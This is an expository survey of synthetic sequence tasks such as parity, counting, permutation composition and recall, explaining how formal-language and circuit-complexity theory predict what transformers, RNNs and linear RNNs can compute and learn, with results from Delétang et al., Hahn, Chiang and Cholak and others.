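# Synthetic sequence tasks as tests of what neural architectures can compute and what they learn

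## What these tasks are and what they are meant to show

A synthetic sequence task is an artificial problem on strings of symbols, with an exact rule that determines the right answer for every string. Researchers usually train small neural networks from scratch on these tasks to find out which computations an architecture (a network design) can carry out and which of those it learns from examples. Because the experimenter wrote the rule, the right answer is not in dispute, and a short program can generate as much data as the experiment needs.

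Parity is the best-known of these tasks. The task is to say whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. The string 1101 contains three, so the answer is "odd". A person can do this for a string of any length by flipping a switch at each 1.

For a neural network, the task raises two questions. The first is whether any setting of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers, or parameters) gives the right answer at every length. The second is whether training, which starts from random weights and adjusts them to fit examples, finds such a setting. For the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, the answer to the first is yes, and the answer to the second is, in practice, almost always no. A test score depends on both answers and on how the experimenter built the test, so the score alone can't separate them.

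### Languages and the devices that read them

A formal language is a set of finite strings over a fixed alphabet. One example is the set of bit strings with an odd number of ones, which includes 1101. A recognizer is a device that takes a string as input and outputs whether it belongs to a given language.

The simplest recognizers are finite automata. A finite automaton has a finite set of states, including a start state, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. It accepts an input if it ends in a state marked as accepting. The automaton for parity needs two states, "even" and "odd", of which only "odd" is accepting. It starts in "even", switches states on a 1, and stays in the same state on a 0. On 1101 it moves to "odd", returns to "even", stays there, and ends in "odd", so it accepts. The languages that finite automata recognize are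 the regular languages, the bottom level of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the kind of memory their recognizers need.

A transducer maps an input string to an output string. If the parity automaton outputs its state after each symbol, 1 for odd and 0 for even, it becomes a transducer that maps 1101 to 1001.

Five tasks recur throughout this field:

| Task | Rule | Example input | Right answer |
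|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Is the number of ones odd or even? | 1101 | odd |
| Counting | Do equally many b's follow the a's? | aaabbb | yes |
| Running sum modulo k | Add up the numbers so far and keep the remainder after division by k | 3 4 1, with k = 5 | 3 2 3 |
| Permutation composition | Apply each rearrangement in turn to a row of objects | Starting from A B C: swap the first two, then swap the last two | B C A |
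| Recall | Return the item that came with a given key | k4 m7 p2, then m | 7 |

Running sums and permutations are both cases of state tracking, which means updating a state correctly with each input. Parity is the smallest case of both. It is the running sum modulo 2, and *M²RNN* (2026), a paper proposing a new recurrent network, observes that it is also the permutation task for two objects, where a 1 swaps them and a 0 leaves them alone. With three or more objects, the order of the moves matters. In the example above, swapping the last two objects first would give C A B.

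Counting puts a different demand on memory because the count can grow without limit, so no finite automaton has enough states to track it. Recall is difficult because the model must keep every pair available until the question arrives, even though the task involves no arithmetic.

### How the architectures process a string

A transformer turns each symbol into a vector, a list of numbers that usually encodes the symbol's position too, and then processes all positions at once through a series of layers. In each layer, every position $i$ has a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. In the operation called attention, position $i$ gives each position $j$ a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ proportional to $\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)$, scaled so that the weights sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. A small feedforward network then transforms the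 result at each position separately. In language models, a mask keeps each position from using anything that comes after it. Each position can still use every earlier symbol directly, which suits recall. But a transformer doesn't carry a state along the string from left to right, so nothing in it corresponds directly to the automaton's switch, and the number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the string.

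A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads one symbol at a time and carries along a state vector $h$ of fixed size. In a nonlinear RNN the update is

$$h_t = \sigma(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the vector for the symbol at step $t$, $W$ and $U$ are matrices of weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as tanh, which squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The same update applies at every step, so the resemblance to an automaton is close: some values of $h$ can stand for "even" and others for "odd". The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a nonlinear RNN with a second state vector and with gates, which control how much of that vector to keep and how much to add to it at each step. Barcelo, Chiang and colleagues, in *Theory of Neural Language Models*, the report of a seminar held in July 2025, note that nonlinear RNNs can represent a recognizer for any regular language.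 They also note the drawback, which is speed. Step 500 cannot start before step 499 has finished, so a computer cannot spread the work on a long string across many processors.

A linear RNN removes the squashing function:

$$h_t = A(x_t)\, h_{t-1} + B(x_t)\, x_t$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ may depend on the input, but once the input is fixed, the new state is a linear function of the old one. Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to a single linear step, so a computer can combine the steps of a long string in parallel. This family includes Gated DeltaNet and state-space models such as Mamba. A linear RNN can solve parity with a state of one number. The state starts at 1 and is multiplied by −1 for each 1 in the string and by 1 for each 0, with nothing added. On 1101 the state runs −1, 1, 1, −1, and a negative final value means "odd". A design that allows only non-negative multipliers cannot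 use this solution. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) notes more generally that the common form of linear update, which treats each entry of the state separately, allows parallel training but cannot perform some computations that a full RNN can.

### Four combinations of capacity and learning

Expressivity, or capacity, is the set of functions an architecture can compute under some setting of its parameters, whether or not training finds that setting. Learnability is whether a given training procedure and dataset lead to parameters that compute a particular function. Changing the optimizer, the data or even the order of the data can therefore change learnability but not expressivity.

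Training data never fully determine the function a network should learn. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) note in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* that the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 has infinitely many possible continuations. Similarly, if a network is trained to compute parity on bit strings of up to 40 symbols, its data fit both a function that computes parity at every length and one that computes parity up to length 40 and answers "even" for anything longer. The inductive bias of an architecture and its training is their tendency to settle on some of the fitting functions rather than others. The usual way to reveal this bias is to test for length generalization, which means correct answers on inputs longer than any seen in training.

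A nonlinear RNN can both represent parity and learn it. Delétang and colleagues trained on strings of 1 to 40 symbols, tested on strings of 41 to 500, and reported the best result from ten random starts. A plain RNN and an LSTM each scored 100%. The best transformer scored 52.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

That transformer result is an example of a function that an architecture can represent but does not learn. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) set the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand so that it computes parity at every length, and confirmed perfect accuracy on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. They then trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads (parallel attention units) from random starting weights. None learned the task under any of the many settings they tried.

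An RNN with a small state cannot represent the recall task, so no amount of training can teach it. Suppose the network reads $N$ bits and only then sees which position to report. If its state holds fewer than $N$ bits of information, it cannot distinguish all $2^N$ possible strings, so at least two different strings must leave the network in the same state. When asked about a position where they differ, the network will give the same answer for both, which is wrong for one of them. Bhattamishra (2026), in *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models*, proves more generally that the state of any recurrent model must grow in proportion to the length of the input, while a one-layer transformer can do the task at a size that grows far more slowly.

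The remaining combination is a task that a network learns but cannot represent. This is impossible if "learned" means correct at every length, but it happens easily on a limited range of lengths. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a set of tasks in which a network tracks the values of variables through a series of assignments. Under one standard model of limited-precision arithmetic, transformers can track variables that are assigned only once, but they cannot track variables that get overwritten in sequences of unbounded length. Transformers with 275 million parameters still learned the overwriting task well on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments. The versions without position encodings began to fail as soon as sequences exceeded 256 assignments.

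A claim that a network cannot represent a task is always about an idealized model of the network, and the idealization can matter. *Yggdrasil* (2026), which proposes another recurrent architecture, summarizes earlier proofs that state-space models with non-negative gates recognize only the star-free languages, which exclude parity, whereas linear recurrences that also allow negative multipliers can recognize any regular language. However, the StateBench paper constructs a Gated DeltaNet with only non-negative multipliers that distinguishes strings of even length from strings of odd length, which is the same as computing parity when the string is all ones. The construction works because the computer rounds its numbers, whereas the earlier impossibility proof for this kind of network assumed exact arithmetic. Trained networks with the same restriction also generalized on StateBench tasks that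 add to a variable modulo a fixed number, which surprised the researchers.

### What success and failure can prove

When a trained network answers correctly, it shows that suitable weights exist, at least for the inputs tested. A failure shows only that one training procedure did not find such weights. They may still exist, as the hand-built parity transformer demonstrates. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge this about the architectures that failed in their study: "we were simply unable to find such a configuration with our training protocol".

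StateBench shows that accuracy alone cannot distinguish a task that an architecture cannot compute from one that it can compute but did not learn. Its transformers failed on long sequences when assignments overwrote variables, as the theory predicts. They also failed on long sequences when each variable kept its first value, although the same theory implies that transformers can compute this task.

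Mixing tasks in the training data can sometimes slow learning. Barcelo and colleagues describe two languages that a transformer learns easily one at a time. In "copy", a string appears twice in a row, and in "pairs", every symbol appears doubled. When the network had to learn both together, with a marker at the start to identify the language, it took about eight times as long to learn copying. Training on copying alone first removed most of the delay. The architecture could handle both languages, so an experimenter who stopped training early would have wrongly blamed it for a problem caused by the order of training.

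The frequency of a task in the training data can mislead in a similar way. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) trained networks on data from a single automaton that produces parity strings along one branch and much easier strings along the other. Reducing the share of parity strings also changes the typical length of the strings, so a poor parity score might reflect scarcity, length or the architecture. They therefore devised a way to fix the exact number of parity examples without otherwise changing the sampling. With this control, the LSTM's error still fell to about a tenth of the transformer's as the number of parity examples grew, while the transformer's error levelled off. This is much stronger evidence against the transformer's ability to learn parity than a raw score would be, but it doesn't show what a transformer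 can represent.

No finite set of test strings can show that a network is correct at every length. A network that is right up to 500 symbols and wrong at 501 passes a test that ends at 500. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues explain in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* that theorists still allow unbounded length because a maximum length would make every language finite and collapse the distinctions between classes of languages. Delétang and colleagues argue, reasonably, that success on strings many times longer than the training strings is strong evidence that the network has found the right algorithm. But they concede that they cannot claim correctness at arbitrary length without extracting and analysing the automaton inside the network.

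### Origins and present use

The method goes back to the late 1980s. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained small RNNs to predict the next letter of strings from a finite automaton, first in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (1988) and then in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* (1989). In the 1989 paper, a network with three hidden units was trained on 60,000 strings averaging seven letters. It then classified 70,000 random strings as grammatical or ungrammatical without error, and predicted correctly throughout strings of more than 100 letters. Fanelli and Manolios, in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* (1994), worked on the harder problem of inferring an automaton from a finite set of positive and negative examples. Other groups tested recurrent networks on counting languages in the mid-1990s.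 Around 2001, LSTMs learned strings of the form aabbcc, with equal numbers of each letter, but according to Delétang and colleagues they generalized only to lengths close to those in training.

The 1989 paper already contains a case where a network learned less than it had the capacity to compute. It describes a second automaton in which the last letter of each string depended on the first, and the letters in between gave no hint of what the first had been. After training on 2.4 million letters, a network with 15 hidden units still treated both endings as equally likely. The probabilities in the middle stretch were then changed to depend slightly on the first letter, and a network was trained on the altered strings. Tested on strings from the *original* automaton, it predicted the last letter correctly in 66.9% of trials. Much of the earlier failure was therefore due to training strings in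 which the first letter was of no use until the very end, rather than to a memory too weak to carry one letter across the gap.

Researchers still use such tasks in 2026 because new architectures keep appearing, and language-model benchmarks rarely show which computations a new design has gained or lost. Designers of linear RNNs, for example, knowingly give up some expressivity for parallel training and need to know what the models can no longer compute. The case for *M²RNN*, which restores nonlinear updates, rests partly on permutation tasks. Tracking a chess position or evaluating a program is at least as hard as composing permutations of five objects, and transformers answering in a single pass and the simpler linear RNNs are thought unable to do this for arbitrarily long sequences. The tasks can also still be hard for the largest models. On StateBench, four commercial models released in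 2026, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well when assignments only set variables to fixed values. When assignments incremented or swapped variables, their accuracy fell to chance level at input lengths somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (word pieces).

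## Choosing a task whose difficulty is known

A tester can interpret a model's failure only after working out what the task requires. Two theories rank tasks by difficulty. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks them by the kind of memory a machine needs if it reads the string one symbol at a time. Circuit complexity ranks them by the number of steps a parallel machine needs if it has the whole string at once. The two theories rank many common tasks differently, and the difference matters a good deal for transformers.

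### Ranking tasks by memory

At the bottom are the regular languages, such as parity, for which a finite automaton's current state is memory enough.

The next level, the context-free languages, requires a stack, which is a pile of symbols with no size limit where the machine can reach only the top symbol. A stack works well for reversing a string, because the machine can add each symbol to the pile as it reads and then remove them in reverse order. That order is wrong for duplicating a string (turning abaab into abaababaab), which requires a tape on which the machine can move back and forth and reach every entry. A machine whose tape is limited by the length of the input recognizes the context-sensitive languages, and one with an unlimited tape is a Turing machine, the general model of a computer. The set of programs that eventually stop belongs to this top level, but it is useless as a test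 because no procedure gives the right answer for every program.

The format of a task can change its level. Binary addition needs a tape if the two numbers arrive one after the other. If their digits arrive in pairs, least significant first, a finite automaton can add them by remembering the carry.

### How well the memory ranking predicts success

In the leading experimental use of this ranking, Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks. Four of the tasks are regular, four need a stack and seven need a tape. All 15 are transductions, although the hierarchy usually ranks recognizers.

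Besides the plain RNN, the LSTM and the transformer, they tested two RNNs with added memory. The Stack-RNN can push symbols onto a stack and pop them off. The Tape-RNN can write to a tape, step along it, and jump left or right by the length of the input. Each can blend its actions in any proportion, which makes it possible to train them by small adjustments to the weights.

The transformers came with five ways of encoding position: none at all, the original sine and cosine waves, RoPE (which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position), ALiBi (which lowers attention weights with distance), and the relative encoding from an earlier model called Transformer-XL. The score is the percentage of output symbols that are right, averaged over the unseen lengths. The researchers counted a task as solved at 90% or more. They took the best result over three learning rates and any other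 settings they varied, as well as over the ten random starts, so each transformer score is the best of 150 runs, against 30 for the plain RNN. Eight of the 15 tasks show the pattern:

| Task | Memory needed | RNN | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | finite state | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Position after a walk on a five-place cycle* | finite state | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61.9 |
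| Reversing a string | stack | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 with brackets* | stack | 41.3 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 59.2 | 32.5 |
| Duplicating a string | tape | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 57.6 | 52.8 |
| Binary addition | tape | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
| Binary multiplication | tape | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 53.1 | 52.2 |
| Sorting a string of five possible digits* | tape | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 99.3 | 91.9 |

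*Guessing scores 20% on the starred tasks and 50% on the others.*

Delétang and colleagues conclude that the Chomsky hierarchy predicts which architectures will generalize, and for RNNs with and without added memory it mostly does. The plain RNN solved all four regular tasks and no others. Adding a stack let it also solve three of the four tasks that require a stack, and adding a tape let it solve four of the seven that require a tape. On the reversal task, the Stack-RNN used its memory as the theory suggests, pushing until the input ended and then popping.

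The exceptions have various causes. Multiplication takes steps that grow in number with the square of the input length, and none of these networks has that many. One stack task is to solve an equation modulo 5 for an unknown, so the machine must in effect work out the equation for every possible value at once. The tape results also depend partly on the tape's design. The Tape-RNN can jump by exactly one input length, which is very convenient for duplicating a string, and it might have done worse without that jump.

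The result of a side experiment is harder to reconcile with the forecast. In one task, the network must identify a hidden symbol in a duplicated string, which should require a tape. A network with a more elaborate kind of stack solved it perfectly, even after the researchers reduced the stack to a single cell. They suspect that the network stored several values in that cell by blending its actions.

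Reporting the best run also makes success look more dependable than it was. The Tape-RNN's best run scored 100% on binary addition, but its average over random starts was 74.3%. The transformer's best run scored 91.9% on sorting, but its average was 35.7%. The best run is useful for judging whether training can find a solution at all, but judging how often it will do so requires the average.

### Why the ranking fits transformers badly

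The transformer failed three of the four regular tasks but solved sorting, which the hierarchy places two levels higher. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that neither transformers nor LSTMs fit the hierarchy. They also found that neither more training data nor more layers overcame the transformer's failures.

Sorting a string of five possible digits is easier than its level implies. The answer depends only on how many times each digit occurs, so five counters are enough. An LSTM can count, and a transformer can do something close to it by giving every position equal attention and averaging, which yields the fraction of the string each symbol makes up. Delétang and colleagues found a transformer using such fractions on the cycle task. The method becomes less reliable as strings grow, because one more occurrence of a symbol in a string of length $n$ changes its fraction by only about $1/n$,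 and the network has to distinguish closer and closer values.

Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023), in *Evaluating Transformer's Ability to Learn Mildly Context-Sensitive Languages*, compared related languages of increasing difficulty. One set, from easiest to hardest, consisted of palindromes (a word followed by its reverse), which are context-free, a word written twice, and a word written three times. Transformers trained on words of up to 11 symbols scored 99.5% on new strings of the same lengths for all three languages. With words of 12 symbols, they scored between 50% and 52% on all three, where guessing gives 50%. The difficulty of the language made no visible difference to the transformers' scores in either test. LSTMs still scored at least 95% with words of 12 symbols. With words of 13 symbols, they scored lower on the harder languages, with 96.0% on palindromes, 90.4% on words written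 twice and 87.5% on words written three times.

### Ranking tasks by parallel steps

A transformer handles all positions at once in a fixed number of layers, so a better yardstick for it is a machine that works the same way. A Boolean circuit is a set of logic gates wired together without loops. Its depth is the longest path from an input to the output, which is also the number of steps it takes if gates work in parallel. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so recognizing a language takes a family of circuits, one for each string length $n$. Three classes matter most here, and in all of them the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$:

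- **AC0:** The depth is constant. The gates are NOT gates and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs.
- **TC0:** As AC0, but with majority gates too, which output 1 if at least half of their inputs are 1.
- **NC1:** AND and OR gates take only two inputs each, and the depth may grow in proportion to $\log n$.

AC0 lies inside TC0, and TC0 inside NC1. Theorists usually also require that one simple procedure generate the circuits for all input lengths. As Strobl and colleagues explain, without this condition a circuit family could have the answer for each length built in, and AC0 would then contain some languages that no computer can decide.

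Parity is outside AC0. A circuit that is an OR of ANDs needs one AND gate for every odd string, or $2^{39}$ (about 550 billion) AND gates for 40 bits. More layers reduce the number of gates, but at any constant depth it still grows faster than every power of the input length $n$. The classic proof fixes most of the input bits at random. A single 0 forces an AND gate to output 0 and a single 1 forces an OR gate to output 1, so the circuit shrinks to a trivial one, but parity still depends on every remaining bit.

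Parity is in TC0 because a constant-depth circuit with majority gates can compute it. With some constant inputs added, a majority gate can test whether a string contains at least $k$ ones. The circuit runs this test for every $k$ at once. On 1101, the tests for 1, 2 and 3 succeed and the test for 4 fails, so there are exactly three ones. A last layer then checks whether that number is odd.

The circuit ranking reverses parts of the Chomsky hierarchy. For a fixed input length, a circuit can reverse or duplicate a string without any gates, because each output symbol is wired directly to a known input position. The language of a's followed by equally many b's has at most one string of each length, so a single AND gate (with some NOT gates) can recognize it. All three tasks are in AC0, below parity. Integer multiplication, which every network in the table above failed at, is in TC0 along with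 parity.

These classes describe only what an architecture can compute. Theorists have shown that transformers without a scratchpad and with realistic precision stay within TC0, so they cannot solve a task outside TC0 for inputs of unbounded length. They may still fail to learn a task inside TC0. Reversal is about as easy for a circuit as a task can be, yet the best of 150 transformers scored 62.3% on it.

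### Permutations and Barrington's theorem

To find a task beyond TC0, theorists use groups. A group is a set of moves that one can combine and undo, such as the rearrangements of a row of objects. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) treats state tracking as the word problem of a group, which is to find the single move that has the same effect as a given list of moves. Parity is the case with two moves, "flip" and "do nothing".

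The word problem of every finite group is in NC1. A circuit can combine neighbouring moves in pairs, so that eight moves become four, then two, then one, and the number of rounds grows as $\log n$. Solvable groups allow a faster method because they can be broken down into a fixed number of stages in which order does not matter. The rearrangements of three objects form one such group. Each rearrangement is a rotation of the row, possibly followed by a fixed swap. One stage of the circuit works out, for each position in the sequence, whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even. Another adds up the rotations modulo 3, reversing the direction of those that come after an odd number of swaps. Both stages are sums modulo a fixed number, which TC0 circuits can compute.

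The group $S_5$, which consists of all rearrangements of five objects, is non-solvable, meaning that it cannot be built up in steps from commutative groups. David Barrington proved in 1989 that the word problem of every finite non-solvable group is NC1-complete, which means that it is in NC1 and simple AC0 circuits can translate every other problem in NC1 into it.

The proof represents logic gates as sequences of moves. The sequence for "P and Q" uses two moves $a$ and $b$ whose order matters. It performs $a$, then $b$, then undoes $a$, then undoes $b$, but leaves out both $a$ steps if P is false and both $b$ steps if Q is false. If either condition is false, the remaining steps cancel and every object ends up where it started; if both are true, the objects end up rearranged. With five objects, $a$ and $b$ can be chosen so that this rearrangement, like $a$ and $b$ themselves, is a cycle through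 all five places. The whole sequence can then serve as a step in a larger sequence of the same form, and so on to any depth. NOT takes only a fixed extra move, and OR can be built from AND and NOT. Each level makes the sequence four times as long, so a circuit of depth $\log_2 n$ becomes a list of about $n^2$ moves. In a solvable group, this nesting stops working after a fixed number of levels because all the moves cancel.

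So no TC0 circuit can compose permutations of five objects, provided that TC0 and NC1 are different classes. Nearly all theorists believe they are different, but nobody has proved it. ECCC's *All reports in year 2026* (2026), the listing of an online archive for complexity theory, shows no such proof among its reports from October and most of November. A tester has reason to keep checking, because researchers are now settling old questions in this field quickly. For example, one of the October reports simplifies a proof by OpenAI that constant-depth quantum circuits of polynomial size cannot compute parity.

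### Tasks that differ in one respect

Parity has two states and $S_5$ has 120. If a network learns the first and fails on the second, the reason could be the complexity class or simply the larger number of states and symbols. Merrill and colleagues avoid this problem by using three groups with exactly 60 elements each:

- **$\mathbb{Z}_{60}$** is addition modulo 60. The order of the inputs makes no difference, and the task is in TC0.
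- **$A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$** combines the 12 rearrangements of four objects that take an even number of swaps with a separate sum modulo 5. Order matters, but the group is solvable, so the task is still in TC0.
- **$A_5$** consists of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. It is the smallest non-solvable group, and the task is NC1-complete.

Each element has its own input symbol, and after each symbol the network must give the combined result so far. The three tasks therefore have the same alphabet, the same number of states and the same chance of guessing correctly. Comparing the first two shows the effect of making the order of the elements matter, and comparing the last two is meant to show the effect of solvability. In training, transformers and Mamba had trouble with the second group as well as with $A_5$. Without the second group, the trouble with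 $A_5$ would have been attributed to its complexity class alone.

The two groups are closely but not perfectly matched. Two elements picked at random from $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$ give the same result in either order a third of the time, compared with a twelfth of the time in $A_5$. In $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$, a network can also compute part of the answer, the sum modulo 5, without using the order of the elements. Either difference might contribute to a gap in results between the two groups.

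Smaller matched pairs are possible too. *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (2024) describes an automaton with two rings of five states and two actions, which are moving one place along the current ring and switching to the other ring. The order of the actions matters only if the rings run in opposite directions. Both versions have the same number of states and the same actions, and both are solvable, so comparing them isolates the effect of order.

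A task outside the hardest class is sometimes the better choice. *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* (2026) uses rearrangements of two independent sets of three objects, which have only 36 joint states. The group of these rearrangements is solvable, so the task is not in the hardest class. It still suits the paper's purpose because the same moves in a different order can give a different answer, and the state space is small enough for a transparent statistical analysis.

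### Working out the difficulty of a new task

A tester who invents a task can show that it is at least as hard as a known one by translating the known task into it. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) does this for following objects that change places in a video. The proof turns each swap in an $S_5$ problem into a stretch of video, so a system that could follow five or more objects through any video could also solve $S_5$. A separate argument shows that the task is no harder than NC1. The translation is not available for four or fewer objects, because their rearrangements form a solvable group.

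Merrill and colleagues do the same for chess. They place a rook and four queens side by side and turn each swap of two pieces into a fixed series of legal moves. Swapping the pieces on a8 and c8, for example, takes 12 moves. A program that tracks the board therefore also solves $S_5$, provided the notation gives only the squares each piece leaves and reaches. Standard chess notation also names the type of piece, which may make tracking easier. Merrill and colleagues found that wording also matters in tasks about who holds which object, since one published version is not NC1-complete but theirs is.

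Two tasks in the same class can still differ in their number of states or in the distance between related symbols. Zajzon, Bouhadjar and colleagues (2026) argue in *SYMSeqBench* for going beyond discrete classes, and they provide software that generates sequences with adjustable structure and measures their complexity at several levels.

The table below places common tasks in both rankings. The entries marked NC1-complete lie outside TC0 only if the two classes differ.

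| Task | What it isolates | Chomsky level | Circuit class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of one among $N$ earlier bits | storage that grows with the input | above regular | AC0 |
| Reversing a string | access to the latest symbol first | context-free | AC0 |
| Duplicating a string | access to the earliest symbol first | context-sensitive | AC0 |
| a's followed by equally many b's | one unlimited counter | context-free | AC0 |
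| Matching brackets, nesting depth limited | a small, fixed amount of nested memory | regular | AC0 |
| Matching brackets, any depth | a counter, or a stack if there are several kinds of bracket | context-free | TC0, not AC0 |
| Parity | one bit of state that every 1 changes | regular | TC0, not AC0 |
| Running sum modulo $k$ | a state with $k$ values, order irrelevant | regular | TC0, not AC0 |
| Sorting over a fixed alphabet | several counters | context-sensitive | TC0, not AC0 |
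| Composing permutations of three objects | a state that depends on order, solvable | regular | TC0, not AC0 |
| Composing permutations of five objects | a state that depends on order, non-solvable | regular | NC1-complete |
| Evaluating a true-or-false formula | nested logic | context-free | NC1-complete |

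## Establishing what an architecture can compute before training it

Besides knowing how difficult the task is, a tester needs to know whether the architecture can perform it. Two kinds of proof can settle this. A construction gives specific weights and shows that they produce the right answer on every input, while an impossibility proof shows that no weights do.

A construction is easy to check, because anyone can load the weights and run the network. An impossibility proof has to cover infinitely many settings of the weights. It usually does this by identifying a resource that the task requires and the network lacks, and memory is the easiest such resource to measure.

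### Counting bits

In the copying task, a network reads a string followed by a marker, then must write out the string. If the string has 128 tokens from an alphabet of 256, each token carries 8 bits, so the string carries 1,024 bits and there are $2^{1024}$ possible strings. After a recurrent network reads the marker, its output depends only on its state, so, as in the recall task, it can copy no more strings than it has states. With a state of 1,000 bits, which is 24 bits short, it can copy at most one in $2^{24}$ of the possible strings, or about one in 17 million.

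Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove the general version in *Repeat After Me*. A network with $b$ bits of state can correctly copy at most a fraction $2^b / D^L$ of the length-$L$ strings over an alphabet of $D$ tokens. The bound holds for any number of weights and however complicated each update is, so it covers LSTMs, Mamba and any future design with a fixed-size state.

A transformer avoids this limit because it keeps vectors for every earlier symbol, so its memory grows with the input. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that finds where the last few symbols it wrote appear in the input, then writes the symbol that comes next there. It can fail only if a run of symbols occurs twice in the input. For random strings, the chance that any run of $n$ symbols repeats is below $L^2/D^n$. In the example above, with runs of four, that chance is less than 1 in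 262,000.

It is worth counting the bits the actual network can store, because storage is often not the obstacle. A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each has room for about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. When Jelassi and colleagues trained a Mamba model with about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 50 letters, it learned those lengths, but its accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer. A string of 60 letters carries fewer than 300 bits, far less than the state of such a model can hold, so the failure at that length was in learning rather than storage.

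### What Hahn proved about parity

Transformers struggle with parity because changing any bit of the input changes the answer. Memory doesn't explain the difficulty, since parity needs only one bit of it. The sensitivity of a task on a given string is the number of single-bit changes that would change the correct answer. For parity on $n$ bits, the sensitivity is always $n$, the highest possible value.

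Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proves two results, the stronger of which concerns hard attention, a simplification in which each head attends only to the position with the highest score. For any transformer of this kind, one can fix a small share of the input bits so that the output depends on at most $c$ of the others, where $c$ is the same for every input length.

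The proof removes one layer at a time. It picks bits that can attract the highest attention scores from many heads and fixes them at the values that do so. Those heads can then no longer attend to most other positions, so each output of the first layer depends on only a few bits. Repeating this step removes the remaining layers. In a long enough string, some unfixed bit then has no effect on the output, but flipping it changes the parity, so the transformer must be wrong on some strings. Hard attention can still handle less sensitive tasks. For example, to check that a string contains only ones, a head only has to attend to a zero if there is one.

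Hahn proves a weaker result for transformers with soft attention, the kind used in practice, which spreads weight over all positions. Changing one symbol out of $n$ changes the final vector by at most a constant divided by $n$, where the constant depends on the weights. Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parities, but the network gives them nearly the same output. As strings get longer, its predictions approach chance level in cross-entropy, a score that penalizes low confidence in the right answer.

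Hahn's proof limits a network's confidence but, as Hahn stated, not its accuracy. A network that gives "odd" a probability of 50.01% for odd strings and 49.99% for even ones has a cross-entropy close to that of guessing, but it classifies every string correctly. Proving that soft-attention transformers cannot evaluate true-or-false formulas with perfect accuracy would settle a long-open problem in circuit complexity.

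### A transformer that computes parity

Hahn's proof does not rule out the two-layer transformer of Chiang and Cholak. Its input has a marker at position 0, before the string. Let $n$ be the number of symbols including the marker, and $k$ the number of ones.

1. The input vector at position $i$ records which symbol is there, the fraction $i/n$, and a number that is $+1$ at even positions and $-1$ at odd ones.
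2. The first attention layer gives every position equal weight. Averaging the "this is a 1" entries yields $k/n$, and averaging the "this is the marker" entries yields $1/n$.
3. The first feedforward network compares each position's $i/n$ with $k/n$. It computes
$$\tfrac{1}{n}\big[\max(0, k-i-1) - 2\max(0, k-i) + \max(0, k-i+1)\big],$$
which is $1/n$ at position $k$ and zero everywhere else. This puts a flag at the position whose number equals the count of ones.
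4. In the second attention layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more to even ones. Each averages the flag, and the network subtracts the second result from the first. The difference $s$ is positive if the flag is at an odd position and negative if it is at an even one.

The input 1101 has three ones, so the flag goes to position 3. The symbol there is a 0, which doesn't matter because the network uses the positions only as a number line. Since 3 is odd, $s$ is positive and the answer is "odd".

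When $n$ is even, the size of $s$ is $2\tanh(c)/n^2$, where $c$ sets how strongly the two heads favor their positions. Because $\tanh(c)$ is always less than 1, the size of $s$ stays below $2/n^2$ for every $c$. On a string of 999 bits, the network assigns the correct answer a probability of at most about 50.00005%. Its predictions are always correct, but their probabilities are barely above chance, as Hahn's result requires.

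Layer normalization can restore the confidence. This standard component rescales a vector $x$ to

$$\frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\text{var}(x) + \epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that clears every entry except $s$ and $-s$, so that the mean is zero. If $\epsilon = 0$, normalization turns these two entries into $\pm\sqrt{d/2}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the vector, no matter how tiny $s$ was. One more weight can then raise the confidence as high as one likes, at every length.

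In practice $\epsilon$ is never zero, and a common value is 0.00001. Once the variance is well below $\epsilon$, the divisor stays nearly constant, so the output shrinks along with $s$. In Chiang and Cholak's measurements, the cross-entropy did not depend on length when $\epsilon = 0$, but with a positive $\epsilon$ it still rose with length towards 1 bit, the value for a coin toss.

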